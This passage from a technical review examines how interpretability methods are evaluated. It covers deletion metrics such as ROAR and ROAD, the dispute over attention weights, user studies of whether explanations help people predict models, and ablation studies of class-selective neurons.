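and the label says whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues deleted the other twelve first. A linear model that was not retrained got worse quickly, whereas retrained models showed no loss until the informative features began to go. They concluded that the test without retraining had been fooled.

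But the shared disturbance η affects all 16 features, so a model can use the twelve uninformative features to estimate it and subtract it from the four informative ones. The least-squares weights confirm this. The weight of an uninformative feature i is proportional to −dᵢ(a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01), which is generally not zero, so the original model did depend on those features. ROAR correctly identified which features in the dataset are informative, and the test without retraining was at least partly right about which features the model used.

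Training a network on damaged inputs avoids both difficulties. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on texts with masked words, so that texts with words deleted later resemble its training data. Performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets, and the network tested is the one being explained. This does not help someone who has to explain a network already in use. For such networks, *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes fine-tuning as a lighter remedy for unfamiliar inputs, and reports that it assessed explanations better than earlier metrics.

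### What the holes give away

Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the area where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. If a map correctly marks the object, ROAR blanks it out, and the retrained network learns the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a bad score.

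This also happens with ordinary photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks, the black-and-white patterns that show which pixels were removed from small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. With one method's masks, the network identified the correct class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the damaged image, then

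I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term cancels the second if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image, but falls to zero if every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour. Rong and colleagues therefore replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise.

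When deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour, ranking eight methods by deleting the most important pixels first gave a correlation of −0.01 with ranking them by deleting the least important first. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the rankings (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so Rong and colleagues dropped that step. Their test, ROAD, took 33 seconds for one method, while ROAR took over an hour.

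However, more consistent scores can still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) improved the scores of saliency maps by blurring them. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurring does not use the network, so it cannot add information about the network.

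That argument is not conclusive by itself. Averaging several thermometer readings adds no information either, yet it gives a better estimate of the temperature, and a blur might likewise clean up a noisy map. A comparison between two random rankings, neither based on the network, is stronger evidence. On bird photographs, ROAR accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Neighbouring pixels in photographs repeat so much of the same information that scattered holes destroy little of it, whereas a solid block can hide the whole bird.

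This makes the 2018 results harder to interpret. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad remove compact regions, so some of their large advantage may come from the shape of what they remove. Random pixels are too weak a baseline for such maps. Song and colleagues found that a measure of blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among methods, and they recommend reporting blurriness alongside the score. They tested only images, and the bias may look different in text. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already encountered the same effect when smoothing its maps brought their ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

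### Disagreement between methods and between metrics

People who use these explanations usually have several to compare. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers also measured disagreement among six methods, for example by the share of top features that two explanations have in common. For a news classifier, under 10% of the top 11 words usually had the same rank in both explanations. For photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

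Some of their measures need to be compared with chance. On a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, they compared the top five. Two random sets of five out of seven share 71% of their members on average, so a high overlap there means little.

Disagreement between methods does not show that any of them is wrong, since they answer different questions. Practitioners still have to choose between them. In 86% of responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

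Faithfulness scores don't settle such cases because they disagree with each other. Tomsett and colleagues tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on a CIFAR-10 network. When they deleted the most important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, gradient × input scored highest. When they used random colours instead, SHAP scored highest. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored highest. The edge detector can score well without using any information about the network because it ranks flat areas, such as patches of sky, as least important, and filling those with a flat colour changes the image little.

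Tomsett and colleagues also used a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. Values under 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. So an average over 10,000 images can have a tiny margin of error and still be a poor guide to which map is best for a new image. They used one small network, and present their results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

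Another way to check a metric is to give it an explanation known to be correct. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, whose path to each answer anyone can read, and expected perfect scores. Two correlation-based metrics gave 0.79 and 0.78 out of 1 for shapes on a black background, but 0.30 and 0.49 on a textured background, where a blacked-out patch stood out. A version of AOPC gave 0.22 and 0.23 on the two backgrounds.

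They conclude that the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A perfect ranking can have an AOPC below 1, as the dog example showed. Their explanations also based each pixel's importance on a statistic of the training data, which may not match the pixel's effect on a single prediction. The fall in the two correlations on textured images is stronger evidence, and it is consistent with the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

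Metrics would still disagree in some cases even if they all worked perfectly. Suppose a model rates a film review at 0.5, plus 0.3 if it contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both, plus 0.1 if it contains "moving". A review with all three words gets 0.9. Deleting "superb" changes nothing, while deleting "moving" lowers the score by 0.1, so "moving" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But "superb" alone gives 0.8 and "moving" alone gives 0.6, so "superb" is the better explanation by sufficiency.

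Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity (which measures how well a map's values predict the effect of chosen changes). They argue that highlighting a word has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether the word is necessary for the model's output or sufficient on its own, and that this choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice in which a US lender must state its "principal reasons" for refusing credit. No metric is therefore best overall, though a metric can still be wrong for a given purpose.

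### The dispute over attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers. An attention layer gives each word a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum of the words' vectors. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by these weights and read the resulting heat map as an explanation.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words matter to a recurrent network's predictions in tasks such as classifying reviews. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and, for many texts, found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

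For example, suppose each word's vector is a single number, −2 for "waste", −2 for "was" and 0 for "movie". Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of −1.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first heat map highlights "waste" and the second highlights "was". In a recurrent network, "was" can have such a negative number because its vector also contains information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace argued that if both maps fit the prediction equally well, neither can be called the reason for it.

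Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the network would never produce the altered weights. Training fits the attention weights together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text. A fair comparison would require training a whole network to give the same predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks and found that how far the attention could diverge without hurting the predictions depended on the dataset. On some datasets, making all the weights equal reduced accuracy very little, so attention could explain little about the predictions there.

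Wiegreffe and Pinter also moved the attention weights into a simpler network that reads each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more than the adversarial ones did, which suggests that they pick out words relevant to the task. Like ROAR, though, this tests a different network from the one being explained. The two sides also meant different things by explanation, since Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to single out one account of a prediction, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that several accounts could be acceptable.

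This work has not produced a general verdict, but it has narrowed the question. An attention weight correctly describes one step of the computation, which is how much of a vector the layer passes on. The weight alone does not show that the answer depends on the word at that position. Anyone who claims that it does has to test the claim on the model and task in question, starting with equal weights as a baseline. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still counts attention heat maps among the pictures that Leavitt and Morcos criticised.

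### When a score counts as evidence

*TSGB* (2021) introduces a saliency method of the same name and reports a deletion score of 0.1564 for it, compared with 0.1621 for DeepLift. Lower scores are better, but a difference of 0.006 between two averages is not enough to show that TSGB's maps are more faithful.

Researchers should first state the claim being tested, which is that the network's output depends more on the pixels TSGB ranks highly than on those DeepLift ranks highly. They should then compare the two methods image by image and report the spread, since a method can have the better average and still lose on nearly half the images. The result should hold when the removed pixels are filled with blurred or neighbouring colours instead of grey. Both methods should beat an edge detector and random blobs as compact as their own maps, and the gap between them should remain after both sets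 of maps are blurred equally. Finally, the metric should score a correct ranking above a wrong one on a network whose workings are known. If the order of the two methods flips at any of these steps, the 0.006 gap reflects how the test was set up.

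## User studies of whether explanations help people predict a model

A heat map can do well on every deletion test and still be useless to the person looking at it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of an explanation that consists of all the network's parameters. It is completely faithful, but nobody could use it to predict what the network will do. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to compare how well people perform with and without it.

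### Levels of evaluation and prediction tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A useful baseline is how much explanations written by other people help them do that work. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task but keeps its essence, so that researchers can recruit lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a formal property, as deletion scores do. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for kinds of explanation that have already been shown to work in experiments with people.

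Many human-grounded studies ask people to predict the model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. Someone who knows that the two-pixel network measures contrast can predict an output of 0.5 for the pixels 0.3 and 0.8. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to produce a different one. Later studies usually change the input themselves and ask for the new output, which is easier to score. How well people do at such tasks is the model's simulatability. (Researchers have tested feature visualisations with similar experiments.)

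### Ruling out other reasons for a good score

A person can predict a model's outputs well without learning anything from the explanation, and Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the study in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to prevent this. One problem is that an explanation of a test input can reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around one input and reports the predicted probability along with the weights. In the forward test, participants therefore studied explanations of some inputs and predicted the outputs for others.

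Participants can also predict a model's outputs by knowing the subject. The network that rated film reviews was right about 81% of the time, so a person who judged every review correctly and assumed the network did too would score about 81%. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which reduces the score for this strategy to 50%. They also measured participants' accuracy on the same examples before showing any explanations. They required a prediction for every input, because letting people skip the hard ones would favour explanations that cover only a few cases.

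The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions, some about film reviews and some about a network that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±9. Showing a similar known example, called a prototype, raised accuracy on counterfactual tasks by 9.5 points. The other methods, including a combination of four, had no clear effect.

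These two gains are weaker evidence than they look because Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons at the 5% level, and about one would be expected to come out significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. But the confidence intervals are too wide to show that the other explanations were useless.

One film review from the study shows how an explanation can fail to help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The Anchor method, which looks for a rule that makes an output very likely, produced a rule with one condition, that the review contain the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the network's rating of an altered review that began "A teary film". The rule could not help them because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

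### Where heat maps helped

For *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 photographs paired with a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?". Some workers had to guess the network's exact answer. Those who were shown its answer after each of their first 50 guesses got 51% of the remaining 50 right, compared with 21% for those who weren't. Other workers guessed only whether the network would be right, and the same feedback raised their accuracy by 13 points from 63%.

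The network was therefore predictable enough for people to learn its habits from examples (it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph showed). The explanations were attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and bars showing the network's confidence in its top five answers. They made no statistically significant difference on either task, with or without feedback. Because the workers were spread over two tasks and many conditions, the study could have missed a small benefit from explanations, but not one as large as the benefit of feedback.

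Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that heat maps helped slightly. Their 64 participants had a technical background and predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, all participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's outputs, and half also saw heat maps of those 12. Participants with heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14.

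Both groups scored below the 71% that a participant with no insight into the network could have achieved by always answering "yes". The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants could have inferred this strategy from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12. Instead, they tended to assume that the network would be right. They predicted this in 67% of cases, although it was right in only 43%, and they correctly predicted 47% of its false detections and 37% of its misses.

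The maps also changed what participants noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features they thought the network relied on were things a heat map can mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among those who did not. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast or brightness, which can also affect the output but have no location to highlight.

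Colin and colleagues tested whether the value of heat maps depends on the task. They recruited 1,150 people online and ran three experiments, each with about 240 participants after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. A control group saw maps that highlight the eye-catching parts of an image without using the network. If those maps had helped, the benefit of the real ones might have come just from making people look more carefully.

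The score is the accuracy of people trained with maps divided by the accuracy of people trained without them, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps gave no benefit. For Grad-CAM on photographs of huskies and wolves, the ratios were 77.6/55.7, 85.7/66.2 and 84.1/62.9, which average 1.34. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
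|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps helped most with the huskies and wolves, where the network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. A map that highlights the snow but not the animal makes this obvious. Maps also helped with leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot easily tell apart, perhaps by directing attention to the veins or the edge of the leaf. No map helped with kit foxes and red foxes, two species that the network often confused.

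Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show viewers where to look but not what to look for. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still does not know which property of the ears matters. Colin and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports their hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible but not yet established, because the three tasks differ in many other ways.

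They also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. The methods that helped people least on the huskies and leaves had some of the best scores. Deletion scores are a poor way to choose a map for a person to use, though they may still measure faithfulness.

### Finding a fault without being warned

People can easily recognise the snow in the wolf photographs as a mistake once a map marks it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a misleading cue that nobody has mentioned. They trained networks on images in which a cue, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background, appeared with one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this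 happened less than 10% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced an output, TCAV scores, or no explanation. TCAV scores measure how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

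| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led participants without a warning to reject the faulty networks, and that only TCAV led warned participants to reject them. The ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty networks one point lower than the normal ones, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. But that lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital that is neutral about a faulty network might still use it.

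TCAV did better with a warning, but someone must first think of the concept to test. In separate measurements, heat maps often highlighted the planted cue even in networks that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the network is faulty.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare types of explainer on this task. This comparison can show that an explanation contains signs of the cue, but not that a person would notice them.

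### Trust, ratings and confidence

Adebayo and colleagues asked for an opinion, but they could check it against a fault they had planted. Many studies measure only whether people trust or like an explanation. In an early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, asked people whether they trusted a network that distinguished huskies from wolves, before and after showing them explanations. Trust fell, which was appropriate because the network was biased. But explanations can also raise trust without justification. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which highlighting words in a text increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

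Hase and Bansal compared participants' ratings of explanations with how accurately they predicted the model's outputs. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the model had given its output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no relation or a modest one. The combined explanation received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

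The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy is even wider when language models explain their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes/no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

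The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a general rule that also applied to the altered question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. Hong and Roth conclude that such explanations can help users understand a model, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so people might do better or worse with explanations from current models.

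### Language models in place of participants

Because experiments on people take time and money, some researchers use a language model as the participant instead. When Hong and Roth did this, explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The gain in the human study was only two points, though that study covered fewer questions and models. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random yes/no guesses would match half the time.

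Language models used in place of people can often predict a model without using the explanation, which is one reason to distrust them as substitutes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The classifiers were wrong on half the test examples, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. With no examples and no explanation, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they predicted every correct output, a score of 70% would require matching 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The language models seem to make many of the same mistakes on their own, and adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

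An earlier remedy was to hide the names of the classes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only paired each hidden label with its real name. It gave no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with. They recommend including an explanation like this as a baseline, using more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. Explanations made the clearest difference on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

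The language models used had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might follow explanations more closely. A model that is better at the task might also depend on the explanation even less. Either way, researchers would have to show that a model's predictions agree with people's before using it to judge what helps people.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

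Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone and one in five tested explanations with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures and reports a much lower share of papers with human studies from a wider search. The search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 also contained terms suggesting that people had evaluated the method. After reading these 253 and excluding 16 as off topic, the researchers found human studies in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

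The true share must be at least this high, and is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. They searched only titles and abstracts, for a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "test", "feedback" or "interview". The search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", because "study" was not on the list. It would also miss papers that describe their experiments only in the main text. The abstract of Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper, for example, does not mention the 200 participants.

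The full set of papers also includes work that may not need a user study, such as explanations meant to help scientists make discoveries they can check directly. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share with user studies would be only 7%. For papers at leading conferences, Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is probably a better guide.

Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some asked only whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation that contained grammatical errors. Many used students to test tools intended for doctors, pilots or security specialists, whose knowledge could affect what they learn from an explanation. Experts are hard to recruit, but simplified studies can be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the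 cost of testing one heat-map method on one of their tasks at $50.

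## Class-selective neurons and their importance to the network

A saliency map explains one output at a time. To describe what a network does in general, researchers often look for units that respond to something recognisable, such as beds in images or praise in film reviews, and assume that these units matter for recognising that thing, or even for the network as a whole. But a unit's responses do not show how much it affects the output, because the responses depend on the connections leading into the unit and the effect depends on the connections leading out. A unit that responded only to beds would have no effect if the next layer gave it a weight of zero.

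Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the inference using a measure adapted from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation across all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class.

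Suppose a unit's average activation is 0.9 for dogs, 0.2 for cats, 0.1 for cars and 0 for ships. The last three average 0.1, so the unit's selectivity index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second unit averages 0.9 for both dogs and cats and 0 for cars and ships. Its index is lower, at (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5, although it separates animals from vehicles better than the first unit does. Dividing all of the first unit's activations by 100 would leave its index at 0.8, so a unit can be highly selective while barely active.

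### Switching off one unit or many

Morcos and colleagues used a small network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss (the error that training reduces) rose on test images. In a convolutional network, they counted one whole grid of activations as a unit. If selective units matter more, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss should be clearly positive. It was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

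They also found that networks which generalised well to new images depended less on individual units. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods that study such units could be misleading. They cautioned that the results might not apply to units selective for features such as curves, because they had tested only class selectivity.

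Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, pointed out a problem with comparing units from different layers. Later layers tend to contain more selective units, but damaging early layers tends to do more harm because every later layer depends on them. In an invented example, two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and switching off each one lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two later units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and switching off each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, yet the rank correlation across all four units is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

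Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged their results over 35 or 50 training runs. They ranked units by selectivity and by mutual information with the class, then switched them off cumulatively, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking. When they ranked all the units in a digit network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more harm than removing units at random. Within single layers, though, the most informative and selective units were generally the important ones.

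They removed many units at once because networks often carry the same information in several places. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, they had to switch off about 250 of the top-ranked units to destroy the network's ability to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Switching off a single unit in such a layer therefore reveals little about that unit.

Simpson's paradox does not fully explain Morcos and colleagues' results, because they also calculated the correlations within each layer. The negative relation in CIFAR-10 came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Differences between the networks may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Morcos and colleagues normally used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance when they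 used it too.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied networks including AlexNet, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Switching off one unit that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, so it would barely affect overall accuracy. Switching off a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half the units each caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when switched off.

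Picking the worst of 365 results will always turn up some large drops, so this experiment needs a control. Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer, and found that the drop for the worst-hit class was smaller than when they removed a single unit. They also found that removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops for the worst-hit class.

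In another test, a simple classifier was given only a unit's selectivity for each class and had to predict which class's accuracy would fall most without that unit. It was right 38% of the time on networks it had not seen before, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. Selectivity is therefore an informative, though far from perfect, guide to which class a unit helps to recognise, even where it is a poor guide to the unit's effect on overall accuracy.

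### Selective units in language networks

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied recurrent networks that translate sentences or predict the next word. They trained a probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations, and ranked the units by the size of the probe's weights. Some properties, such as being a determiner like "the", depended on few units, while others, such as being a verb, were spread across many. Amjad and colleagues' summary of the results reports that removing highly ranked units hurt part-of-speech tagging more than removing the same share of low-ranked ones.

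The probe does the tagging in that experiment, so it will naturally get worse when it loses the inputs to which it gives the largest weights, whether or not the translation network uses them. For English parts of speech, the probe reached 93.5% accuracy on the translation network, only slightly above the 91.6% for a baseline of giving each word its most common tag. Dalvi and colleagues also switched off units in the translation and language networks themselves and measured the quality of the translations and predictions, which is the more relevant test of whether the networks depend on those units.

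The best-known selective unit in a language network is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. Their network had learned only to predict text, yet one of its units tracked whether the text was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest switched this unit off in 2019. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes the effect on performance as "equivocal", while Leavitt and Morcos's position paper says that it had "minimal impact" on the network's ability to detect sentiment. A minimal impact would count against the idea that the network's handling of sentiment depends on this one unit, but it would not show that the network ignores the unit, since other units may carry the same information.

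### Training networks to be less selective

All these experiments remove units from a network that learned with them in place. Removing a beam from a finished house may bring down the roof, but it does not show that every house needs a beam there. To find out whether networks need to learn selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. They added a term for selectivity to the loss:

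loss = −log p(correct class) − α × (mean selectivity).

The first part of the loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability p. The second part uses the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training can reduce the loss either by classifying better or by making units less selective. Leavitt and Morcos left the output layer out of the average because each of its units stands for one class and so has to be selective.

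They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with 20 copies of each network at each setting. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
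| ResNet20 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20 | By a factor of about 20 | Falls by about 2% |
| VGG16 | By a factor of 5 | Falls by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | By a factor of 10 | Falls by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 it reduced the accuracy of ResNet18 to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by encoding its selectivity in combinations of units. Suppose one unit averages 0.6 for dogs and 0.4 for cats, and another averages 0.4 for both. Their selectivities are 0.2 and 0. But subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2 for dogs and 0 for cats, a selectivity of 1, and the next layer can easily compute this difference.

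Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had moved from single units into combinations of units by searching for the combination with the highest selectivity. The highest value they could find fell as the penalty grew, so not all of the selectivity had moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest value stayed about the same whatever the penalty. That makes sense, because the output layer needs combinations that tell the classes apart.

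The results are good evidence that these networks do not need highly selective units to classify images well. One network that works with very low selectivity is enough to show that high selectivity is unnecessary, at least for that task. The selectivity index could still miss some information about the class, because it averages each unit's activations over the whole image and so ignores where the unit is active.

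The evidence that selectivity is harmful is weaker. Penalties often improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, so this one may have helped ResNet18 for a reason unrelated to what selective units do. The penalty also did not improve accuracy in the two CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy fell at positive α, which shows that raising selectivity above its usual level is harmful, but does not show that the usual level is harmful.

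### Readable units that control the output

Other experiments show that changing readable units can change what a network does. In 2019, Bau and colleagues introduced GAN dissection, which identifies sets of units in an image-producing generative adversarial network (GAN) that control whether something, such as a window or a person, appears in the image. Leavitt and Morcos cite it as a good example of a causal claim, because showing only that the units are active when a window appears would be much weaker evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point to a 2020 study in which Bau and colleagues found that manipulating certain readable units affected a model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice between single units and larger structures as a hypothesis to test.

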